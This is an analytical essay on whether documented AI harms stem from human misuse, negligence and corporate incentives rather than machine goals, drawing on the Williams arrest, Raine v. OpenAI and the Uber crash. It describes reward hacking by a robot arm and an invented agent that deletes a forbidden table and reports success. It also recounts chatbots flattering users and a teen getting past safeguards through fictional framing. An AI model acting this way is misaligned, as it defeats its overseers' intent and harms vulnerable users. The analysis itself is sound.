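# The argument that AI harms come from people, not from machine goals

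## The argument and the terms it depends on

Some critics hold that people cause the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) and that machines' own goals play no part. In their view, some people use AI systems to do wrong, some release them carelessly, and some build them to profit at the public's expense. The critics conclude that governments should regulate AI much as they regulate other products, and that the harms so far give no reason to fear systems that act against their makers. Scholars of AI ethics and executives of AI companies both use the argument, though they blame different people. DAIR (2023), a research institute critical of the large AI companies, gave a short version in reply to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. It wrote that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems."

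Laid out in steps, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Misuse, negligent deployment and corporate incentives explain the documented harms of AI.
2. That explanation needs no machine goals.
3. Concern about misalignment would need support from harms that do require machine goals.

Conclusion: AI calls for tool regulation.

Misalignment means that a system competently pursues something that neither its developer nor its user intended. A machine goal is an outcome that a system reliably steers towards even as obstacles change. A system can have a goal in this sense without being conscious or malicious, as a chess program does when it reliably reaches checkmate whatever its opponent plays. Tool regulation means governing the uses, makers and operators of AI with rules like those for other products, with no special provision for systems that act against their makers' intentions.

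Premise 2 is needed as well as premise 1 because a harm can have a good human explanation that still includes a machine goal, as when a firm carelessly releases a system that steers towards a result nobody wanted. Premise 3 is a strict rule about evidence. It counts only past harms as support for concern about misalignment, not laboratory experiments or reasoning about how training works. Without this rule, premises 1 and 2 would establish only that past harms do not support the concern, and other evidence or reasoning could still support it. The conclusion also relies on an unstated norm that regulators should make special provision only for dangers that have this kind of support.

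Much of the disagreement seems to lie beyond premise 1. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break the AI-risk arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and find where opposing arguments diverge. On existential risk, disputes about present facts made up 19.0% of the root disagreements, compared with the 38.6% expected from the share of factual premises in the arguments. Disputes about what causes what made up 40.1%, and disputes about forecasts 25.7%. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if two people can agree on every incident so far and disagree about what those incidents are evidence for.

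*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a closely related argument, the Argument from Human Frailty. It starts from the premise that human frailty (limits of knowledge, care and character) is necessary for AI to pose an existential risk, and concludes that scenarios of machine takeover deserve little extra money or attention. That argument concerns a catastrophe that has not happened, while the argument about documented harms starts from incidents that anyone can look up, which makes its first premise easier to check. But the argument about documented harms ends with a proposal for how the law should treat a whole technology.

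### Three claims that people run together

Three claims often accompany the argument, sometimes in the same sentence. The impossibility claim is that machines cannot have goals. The track-record claim is that machine goals have not yet caused harm. The accountability claim is that talk of machine goals lets companies escape blame. Premise 2 depends only on the track-record claim. DAIR wrote that language which anthropomorphises automated systems "misattributes agency", and immediately added that accountability lies with the builders. The first remark can be read as a claim about what machines are and the second as a claim about who should be held responsible, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

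Many people worry most about human conduct now but don't rule out harm from machine goals. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, turned attention to people who "negligently, recklessly, or maliciously use AI systems". They expected a "rogue human" with AI's help to do any given harm long before a rogue AI could. They also granted that the advances of 2023 had perhaps raised the probability that some future system will go rogue. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, likewise put mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse first, while calling extinction by a rogue superintelligence (a system better than people at almost any cognitive task) "not an impossibility". Both groups also had a view on where public attention should go, but the track-record claim does not require one.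 An insurer who has found human error in every one of a thousand insurance files can accept the track-record claim without having an opinion on later machines or corporate rhetoric.

The accountability claim is about the effects of how people talk about AI. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that scrutinises automated decision-making, objects that treating superintelligence as destiny makes controlling it the most urgent question for humanity, above democratic governance and corporate accountability. This objection would still apply if AI systems did have goals. A court can find that a dog meant to bite and still hold its owner liable. Similarly, a critic can believe that an AI system has already done damage in pursuit of a goal and insist, for that very reason, that its maker be held liable.

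The impossibility claim is harder to hold alone. If "goal" keeps one meaning throughout, anyone who accepts the impossibility claim must also accept the track-record claim, because goals that cannot exist have never hurt anybody. Accepting the first and rejecting the second requires using "goal" in two senses. A philosopher who reserves "goal" for creatures with desires can deny that any machine has goals and still accept that some system has worked around one obstacle after another to reach a result nobody asked for, doing damage on the way. She holds the impossibility claim in her own sense of the word and rejects the track-record claim in the behavioural sense. She may also think that loose talk of machine goals does not help companies at all. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) offers a way to avoid the dispute over the word. The paper defends talk of goals even in current systems, but its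 argument also allows doubters to stipulate that the systems in question are goal-directed autonomous agents. It adds that developers have strong incentives to build such agents rather than mere tools.

### Language models, agents and reward hacking

Most of the recent dispute concerns language models, which are programs that take in text and compute how likely each possible fragment of a word is to come next. Adding a likely fragment and repeating the step produces sentences, computer code or a plan of action. Developers start with a very large set of adjustable numbers and, rather than writing rules by hand, run a procedure that changes the numbers a little at a time until the program predicts a huge body of existing text well.

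A system that predicts text well is not yet a useful assistant, so developers train it further by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The system makes an attempt, a scoring rule (the reward function) scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. Developers choose the scoring rule, but high scores can also go to behaviour they did not choose and often did not foresee.

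Reward hacking is obtaining a high score by a route that the designers of the task did not want. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that was meant to learn to grasp objects and was rewarded when a camera showed the object in its grasping area. But a single camera gives a flat picture, so an arm that holds its gripper between the lens and the object can score as well as one that picks the object up. Trial and error may well lead to this shortcut first, and the arm doesn't need any wish to cheat for that to happen. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reports that agents that exploit flaws in their reward functions have typically shown "benign but unintended behavior". Both sides of the debate can use the robot arm as an example, since the designers made a human error in writing a poor scoring rule and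 the arm became competent at something they never intended.

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take many actions in sequence with little supervision. The model produces a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots. Safety therefore depends on the agent's instructions, tools and surroundings as well as on the model. Among other measures, the paper recommends sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to isolate a system under test from the outside world. For example, an agent might work on a copy of a database with no internet connection. How well a sandbox isolates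 the agent depends on how well people set it up.

### Four terms and four invented cases

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm or break a rule. Suppose that a fraudster clones a woman's voice from a wedding video and telephones her father to ask for bail money. The software does exactly what its user wants. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the defining feature of misuse is that the user supplies the harmful objective and AI changes what that user can accomplish. The size of that change depends on the user's skill, the model's reliability and the other tools available, so anyone who says that AI made the fraud possible should compare it with what the fraudster could have done without AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a narrower definition, under which the user must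 also be acting against the developer's intent. The wider definition also covers developers who use their own systems for fraud.

Better alignment does not remove this danger. A system that reliably does what its user wants will do so even when the user is a fraudster, and *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier.

Negligent deployment means that a person or organisation builds, tests or releases a system without the care that would have prevented a foreseeable harm. Suppose that a benefits agency buys a program that flags suspicious claims, does not test it on old cases, and stops payments to 3,000 households, most of which had claimed correctly. Nobody intended to harm these households, and the program was not pursuing a goal. An opinion article in Scientific American addressed this type of harm when it urged policymakers to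 study what happens when institutions delegate authority to automated systems, including the disempowerment of the poor. Shah and colleagues would class the agency's failure as a mistake, their term for harm that a system causes without knowing that it would, and they expect ordinary engineering practice such as testing to prevent most such failures.

The word "foreseeable" in that definition limits negligent deployment to failures to take care that somebody could reasonably have taken. Swoboda and colleagues point out that a determined defender of the argument can trace any technological harm to some human failing by going back far enough through the decisions that led to it. The claim that people are responsible would then be trivially true and of no use to a regulator. With the limit, an investigation can confirm or refute a charge of negligent deployment, and premise 1 could turn out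 to be false.

A corporate incentive is a commercial pressure, such as competition or revenue, that makes harmful design or careless release more likely. Suppose a firm tunes a companion chatbot to increase the time people spend with it. The tuning favors replies that flatter users and discourage them from logging off, and a lonely teenager stops seeing his friends. Of these pressures, competition is the one experts have rated. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years. The panel gave races between developers or states a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest score. But the firm in the example would have an incentive to keep people chatting even without a rival, as long as it earns more when they stay longer.

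Whether the chatbot is also misaligned depends on what the firm intended. If the firm wanted long sessions and accepted the flattery that came with them, the system did what its developer intended and is not misaligned under the definition. If it wanted people to stay because the conversation was good, the flattery is reward hacking. Experts disagree in the same way about real cases. One panellist in the survey by Saeri and colleagues named competitive dynamics as a major factor in documented suicides that involved chatbots, while *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could exploit alignment methods, attributes reported suicides to missing or faulty alignment. Both may be right, because one harm can have several but-for causes, meaning factors without which it would not have happened. Shah and colleagues likewise describe their own list of misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural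 risks as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

People dispute the misalignment example most. A programmer tells an agent to move the company's customer records to a new database overnight and explicitly tells it to delete nothing in the live system. An old table blocks the last step. The agent deletes the table, completes the move and reports success.

On one reading, this is misalignment. The agent was competent, it finished the job, and it removed an obstacle in a way its user had forbidden and its developer presumably did not want. A defender of premise 1 will answer that this was negligent deployment, because the programmer gave an unreliable program the power to delete live records, nobody kept a backup, and the vendor sold the agent without testing whether it obeys prohibitions. A third reading is that the agent simply failed, because the prohibition came much earlier in a long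 text and had little influence on the final command. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, classes both reliability problems and possible loss of control as malfunctions, so its categories would not separate a simple failure from misalignment.

Experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues disagreed about nearly the same case. One attributed such harm to the human values that a model takes on from people, and denied that the AI's own goals caused it. Another replied with an anecdote from social media about a coding agent that dropped a table in a production database. This expert wrote that the agent was pursuing a subtask it had listed for itself as part of a human's larger aim, and that this was enough to call the subtask an AI goal in conflict with a human one, even if machines do not acquire goals as people do.

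The deletion can have human origins and still count as misalignment under common definitions. Under the definition in *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, people may introduce misaligned behaviour during design and development, for example through reward hacking. Industry usage is looser still. IBM's list of misaligned actions, which the same study quotes, includes using agents for purposes beyond their intended use, which would cover the fraudster with the cloned voice.

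Shah and colleagues would ask whether the agent knew that it was acting against the developer's intent, with "knew" defined broadly enough to include a bias that training has made instinctive. The behavioural definition of a machine goal gives a more practical test. The log of a single night is consistent with either a goal or a slip, but an investigator can repeat the night's work with different obstacles, such as a locked table, a missing password or a differently worded prohibition. If the agent gets past each of them and finishes the job, its behaviour is steering towards completion. If it stops at most of them, the deletion looks like a slip.

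## How AI ethics scholars and companies each use the argument

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote the DAIR statement of 31 March 2023. They had earlier written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which described a large language model as a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team until a dispute that began with that paper ended their time at the company.

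The open letter they were answering came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. More than 2,000 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The four agreed with some of its recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it. They objected that the letter drew attention to imagined "powerful digital minds" and ignored harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build their products, synthetic media were spreading, and power was concentrating in a few hands.

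The four wanted regulators mostly to require disclosure and impose liability. Companies would have to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and publish what data they trained a system on and how they designed it. Builders would be liable for what their products produce. The four also wanted a say for the people most affected, including gig workers, artists whose work had been used as training data, and workers traumatized by filtering the outputs of generative systems.

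They described the race to build larger systems as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". This is the corporate-incentive form of premise 1, and it matters in practice because a government can change decisions but not fate. They disagreed with the letter mainly over the reason for acting, and their argument is not an objection to a pause. A pause would be another decision, imposed on companies by governments, so someone could accept everything the four wrote about responsibility and still sign the letter.

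Bender has since developed this view further with Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "artificial intelligence" is chiefly a marketing term, which sellers apply to a mix of technologies so that each gains prestige from the others. They group people who predict catastrophe with people who promise abundance, because both assume that the technology is immensely powerful and on its way. The 2023 statement was addressed mainly to regulators, but Bender and Hanna also address workers and customers, encouraging them to ask what a system was built to do, to refuse it where they can, and to make fun of it.

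### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters, for a theft he had nothing to do with. A false face-recognition match had linked him to the theft of five watches, worth about $3,800, from a Detroit shop in October 2018. Police held him for about 30 hours. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the New York Times as *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), and it became the first publicly known wrongful arrest in the United States to result from such a match.

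Face-recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and looks for stored photographs with similar numbers. One stored photograph will always be the closest, even if the person isn't in the collection, so someone must decide how similar a photograph has to be to count as a match and what to do with the result.

People made a long series of such decisions in this case. Michigan had bought its system from a vendor, DataWorks Plus, whose manager told Hill that the company did not formally measure the accuracy or bias of the algorithms it resold. A state police examiner searched the state's photographs using a dim still from the shop's security video, which showed a man in a cap who was not facing the camera. The search produced an old driving-licence picture of Williams. The examiner's report carried a warning in capital letters that the result was an investigative lead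 and not probable cause for an arrest.

A Detroit detective then put the licence picture into a line-up of six photographs. He showed it to a loss-prevention contractor who had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video, and she picked Williams. The police requested a warrant on that basis, and a magistrate granted it. No officer had asked Williams where he was on the day of the theft. During questioning, Williams held the still up beside his face, and one of the detectives conceded that the computer must have got it wrong, but the police still kept him in custody until that evening.

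The case supports premise 1 about as well as any single case could. At each step a named person or organisation could have acted differently, and most of the alternatives would have taken little effort. The case also supports premise 2, because the software ranked photographs and did not pursue a goal. The police and the state committed what this report calls negligent deployment. The harm was foreseeable. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms for NIST, the US standards institute, and found that many of them wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Their study came out only the month before the arrest, but Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had already reported a related disparity in *Gender Shades* (2018), a study of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph.

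Williams sued in 2021 with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one without independent evidence. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's weaknesses and to review cases going back to 2017. These terms bind the police, who used the software, but not the companies that made and sold it, which were not parties to the suit. By the reasoning in the 2023 statement, that leaves half of the problem untouched.

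Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) discuss Williams's arrest as one example of harm in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They argue that debates on AI ethics tend to assume that a system does what its seller claims, and go straight to asking whether using it is fair. Many systems do harm because they do not work. Some attempt a task that nobody can do, such as telling from a face whether a person is a criminal. Others have faults in their design or code, break down when conditions differ from those in testing, or never had the abilities that the seller advertised. In 2020, Detroit's police chief, James Craig, estimated that the software, which his department was still using, would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time if officers relied on it alone.

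Another of their cases resembles the invented benefits agency in the previous section. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the system's automated findings and concluded that about 93 percent were wrong. By then it had demanded repayments and penalties from people who had committed no fraud, some of whom had gone bankrupt.

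The paper suggests starting with existing laws. Consumer protection law punishes false claims about a product, and product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective ones. Both would regulate AI as a tool, and neither requires a regulator to first decide what fairness means.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* adds a reason to doubt that machine goals lie behind past harms, since a product that cannot do its job is unlikely to be pursuing any goal competently. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about predictive software in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). But Raji and her co-authors wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and mostly about systems that score or classify people. Their finding holds for those products, but it cannot be extended to an agent that does finish its tasks, because misalignment in that case would mean competently pursuing the wrong goal.

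### Code that people own

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI companies. In June 2023 he published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which Guzman (2023) described as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) includes the passage in which he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He wrote that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people".

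This is the impossibility claim, combined with a claim about control. The first three parts of the quoted phrase, that people will build, own and use AI systems, are true, and nobody in the dispute denies them. But it does not follow that people will control the systems, and people who worry about misalignment question whether control will come with ownership. Michigan did not build MIDAS, but it owned a licence to the system and used it, and for two years MIDAS sent out false accusations that no official had intended. Evolution does not settle the question of control either, because the simulated robot arm in the previous section learned its shortcut with no struggle for survival in its past.

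Andreessen accepted one of the risks he discussed, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He answered that most of those things are already crimes, so governments can enforce existing laws and use AI for defence. His firm has since urged lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* reports that he wanted large companies and start-ups to build as fast as they could, open-source AI to spread without barriers, and governments to work with the private sector on the remaining risks. He also warned against letting big companies use "incorrect claims of AI risk" to establish a cartel that the government protects from competition.

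Richards and colleagues, a group of three academics and a vice president of Google, make a milder version of the claim about control. Without denying that machines can have goals, they argue that AI depends on people for its energy, chips and networks, that "data centers do not build themselves", and that each step towards a fully automated economy would give people another chance to intervene. Unlike Andreessen, they give a reason to think that control will last, and events could prove that reason wrong. They also share one of his worries about regulation. They write that limits on the open release of models might make sense against a rogue system but could get in the way of rules for transparency or against monopolies.

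In 2025 and 2026 the industry shifted from arguing about what machines are to questioning the motives of people who disagreed. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US vice president JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. That October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that people were dealing with "a real and mysterious creature", not a predictable machine. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In January 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained on the podcast *No Priors* about the damage done by well-respected people with a "doomer narrative".

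None of the three made the whole argument that AI harms come from people, but they attributed a motive to those who reject it. By then the position also had financial backing. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state laws on AI.

### The misuse defence in Raine v. OpenAI

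Andreessen wrote about "people" in general, but a company that is sued has to say which people it means. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that the chatbot gave their son information about methods, helped him write a note and advised him against telling his parents about an earlier attempt. According to Fortune (2025), they blame GPT-4o, the model he used, for its humanlike manner and its tendency to flatter and agree, and they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

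The family's *First Amended Complaint* puts this in ordinary product-law terms, claiming defective design and failure to warn under both negligence and strict liability (under which a maker can be liable without having been careless). It also presents a corporate incentive as the actions of particular people. The defendants include ten unnamed employees, whom the family accuses of removing safeguards to increase engagement, and ten unnamed investors, whom it accuses of pressing for an early release that cut short the testing.

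OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025, denying that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), its main grounds were that Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that went back years before he used it, and that it had directed him to crisis resources and people he trusted more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued, in a sentence quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, that if the death had any "cause" at all, the harm came in whole or in part from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". This wording relies on the terms of use, which, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* points out, forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm and getting around its safeguards.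 OpenAI says Adam got around the safeguards by claiming that his questions were about a fictional character.

Lawyers routinely plead fallback arguments like this one to avoid losing the right to raise them later, so it would be unfair to read the sentence as OpenAI's considered theory of how AI does harm. It does show how a company can use the argument from human causes to defend itself. The words "in whole or in part" also allow for other causes, so a jury could accept the sentence and still find that the design contributed.

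Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT in exactly the way it was programmed to act. He said the company had rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing and had changed the model's written guidelines so that it would stay in conversations about self-harm. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint used selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

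Much may depend on whether the misuse was "unforeseeable". A manufacturer in California must allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a user's misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not have expected it. Otherwise, a jury can reduce the damages by the user's share of the fault. OpenAI's evidence of a hundred referrals to crisis resources suggests that safeguards were working, but also that the software detected the danger a hundred times and the conversations continued. A rule against using a chatbot for self-harm is also some evidence that the company foresaw such use.

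Misuse includes deliberate rule-breaking, so Adam's use of ChatGPT may well count. But the company writes the rules, and with broad enough terms of use it can classify nearly any harmful conversation as misuse. Calling it misuse then does little to show who could have prevented the harm. Adam's case is very different from that of the fraudster with the cloned voice, who brought a harmful plan to the software and aimed it at somebody else.

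No jury has yet weighed these claims. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court joined the Raines' suit with eleven others for coordinated handling as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. Murphy stayed all twelve cases until a judge was assigned to run them together, which halted argument over whether the complaints were legally sound. He did not rule on who caused any of the deaths.

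The other plaintiffs also blame design. Their request for coordination lists a memory that stores intimate details, mannerisms that imitate empathy, flattery that mirrors the user's mood, and constant availability. They say they want to apply "traditional product liability concepts" to technology companies, and concede that appeal courts have so far given little guidance on chatbots. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) likewise describes old legal theories being applied to a new technology.

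IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports another suit, from October 2026, over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day schedule for stopping the drug that controlled her seizures and urged her to keep it from her doctors. Their lawyers point to OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, in which the ban on reproducing copyrighted text is a firm rule that users cannot override, while the guidance on regulated medical advice ranks lower. They argue that if the company could build a hard limit for copyright, it could have built one for prescriptions. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking, noted that it had since withdrawn the model, and had not yet answered in court. The allegations are unproven, but the lawyers' argument shows how a plaintiff can trace a machine's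 output to a human decision, in this case how to rank the two rules.

That same month, Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the families, announced three more negligence suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Which people are to blame

The two versions agree about Robert Williams more than one might expect. Andreessen could say that the software was a tool that the police misused, and he would have little objection to the Detroit settlement, which put rules on the police. The 2023 statement would accept this and also blame the vendor that sold an algorithm without measuring its errors, and the state that bought it. Both versions can comfortably blame the user because the user was a police force with power over the man who was harmed.

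In Raine, the user was the person who died, so blaming the user means blaming the victim. The two versions of the argument place responsibility differently here. The 2023 statement put "the onus of creating tools that are safe to use" on the companies that build and deploy them, while OpenAI's fallback position puts at least part of it on a teenager who had agreed to its terms. The phrase "people cause the harm" fits both positions, so it is a poor guide to policy until someone specifies which people.

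The industry's reply deserves consideration. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025, according to figures the plaintiffs themselves cite. Among that many people, some will be in crisis whatever the company does, and some will look for ways around any safeguard. If a company must answer for everything its product produces, it in effect insures every user's life. A company might reasonably ask how many of the users in crisis or evading safeguards a more cautious chatbot would have helped, and how many it would have turned away when they had nobody else to talk to. Neither side has published an answer.

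The industry's case is strongest where the user sets out to hurt someone else. Hindustan Times describes a suit by the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that the accused gunman discussed his plans with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had failed to design it to recognise the threat. If she is right, the gunman misused ChatGPT, and OpenAI may also have been negligent in deploying it. The Florida Attorney General goes further in a complaint against OpenAI and Altman, blaming the company's "careless introduction of ChatGPT to Florida and the world" for helping mass shooters and encouraging vulnerable people towards suicide. The complaint ties this to a rise in OpenAI's valuation from about $17 billion to more than $850 billion in under four years. This is close to DAIR's account of profit and carelessness, and it comes from a state's chief law officer,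 so the ethics version of the argument is no longer made only by academics.

The two sides propose different remedies because they blame different people. DAIR wants companies to have duties before harm occurs, chiefly disclosure, and liability afterwards. Andreessen wants the police and the courts to deal with wrongdoers while developers keep building. DAIR would see his phrase "controlled by people" as a way to avoid mentioning that the people in control are few and rich. Andreessen listed "AI ethicist" alongside "AI risk researcher" as jobs that pay people to be alarmed. Bender and Hanna would dislike that grouping, because they think the researchers worried about extinction are on Andreessen's side.

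The lawsuits also bear on the accountability claim, because at least one company seems to have tried to blame its own machine. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about a refund. The Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and made the airline pay. California's Assembly Bill 316 (2025) now bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

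In its answer in Raine, OpenAI said that a person had misused its product. It did not claim that ChatGPT had a mind of its own, even though the company talks about aligning superintelligence. A critic who wants companies held to account therefore has to watch for both arguments, since a company can shift blame onto a user at least as easily as onto a machine.

### The charge that risk talk is marketing

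Both versions of the argument come with the same accusation against people who warn about misalignment. DAIR's statement referred to "fearmongering and AI hype". An article in The Conversation says that the idea of alignment casts AI companies as guardians who protect the public from rogue AI, when they develop systems that may well do harm. The article argues for leaving the rules to public debate and democratic institutions and questions whether technologists should decide which risks count, but it grants that alignment research may be useful. On the industry side, Andreessen drew a comparison with Prohibition in the United States, when sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. He wrote that the bootleggers in AI are chief executives who would make more money if they were protected by regulation.

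The accusation has some plausibility. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may notice only the claim about power. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies continued to build AI afterwards.

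People who worry about misalignment reply that a speaker's interest in a conclusion does not make it false. They add that the worry is older than the companies, since Alan Turing, who had no commercial interest in the matter, said in a 1951 lecture that one should expect machines to take control at some stage. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who also signed the statement of May 2023, do not run AI companies, and Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want governments to stop the development of superintelligence altogether, which makes little sense as advertising for it. Skeptics can answer that the origin of the worry does not explain its present fame, because companies can fund, repeat and benefit from an idea they did not invent.

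A laboratory's interest in warning that its own systems are dangerous can make the warning nearly worthless as evidence, but it does not make the warning a sign of safety. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain kind of system is dangerous, and a laboratory that sells such systems then warns that it is. Since warnings attract attention either way, suppose the laboratory would issue one with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not. The warning multiplies the odds of danger, which were 1 to 9, by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the chance of danger rises from 10 percent to about 11. If the laboratory would have warned only half as often in the absence of danger (0.4 instead of 0.8), the chance would rise to 20 percent. The warning would lower the chance below 10 percent only if laboratories warned more often when there was no danger.

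Everyone else in this dispute also has a stake in it, so their claims deserve the same skepticism. Andreessen's firm owns shares in AI companies, and his assurance that AI is under control deserves about as little weight as a rival's alarm. OpenAI may have to pay for a death it denies causing. The families' lawyers may earn a share of what they win, Florida's attorney general holds an elected office, and Bender and Hanna have a book to sell. None of this shows that any of them is wrong. Admissions against a speaker's own interest carry more weight, as when Andreessen concedes that AI will help bad people do bad things, or when Detroit's police chief says that his own software mostly misidentifies people.

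Evidence that others can examine needs less of this discount. A jury will learn more from the transcripts in the Raine case than from either party's description of them, and an experiment on misalignment is stronger evidence once people outside the laboratory have repeated it. But an interested party often decides what others get to see. AI companies hold the models, the training records and the results of tests that they chose not to publish, so both their published warnings and their reassurances may be selective. In 2023 DAIR asked for disclosure to expose harms such as data theft and exploitation, but that disclosure would also help outsiders check whether a laboratory's claims about misalignment accurately describe its systems or are merely advertising.

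## Human fault and machine behaviour as causes of the same harm

According to Premise 1, the documented harms of AI come from misuse, negligent deployment and corporate incentives. The main question in the cases of Robert Williams and Adam Raine is which people to blame, but a person's fault does not rule out the machine's behaviour as another cause. Both human fault and machine behaviour contributed to a fatal crash in Arizona.

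On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. A safety driver was at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) reports that federal investigators first found that the car's software had misclassified Herzberg and that Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, explains that the emergency brake was off because the engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

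The causes of this death, the responsibility for it and the best way to prevent another are separate questions. The causes include the software's error, the disabled automatic braking, the driver's inattention and the pressure on the engineers. Responsibility also depends on what each person knew and could have done. Arizona prosecutors decided not to charge Uber and charged only the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The best way to prevent another death depends on what each change costs and how many crashes it would stop. Leaving automatic braking on would protect people from every car in the fleet, and it would be a good remedy even if nobody deserved blame for turning it off.

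### Causes as parts of a set

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would still have happened if one factor were removed and everything else stayed the same. Herzberg would probably have lived if the car's automatic emergency braking had been switched on, and she might well have lived if the driver had been watching the road. The disabled braking and the driver's inattention can therefore both be but-for causes.

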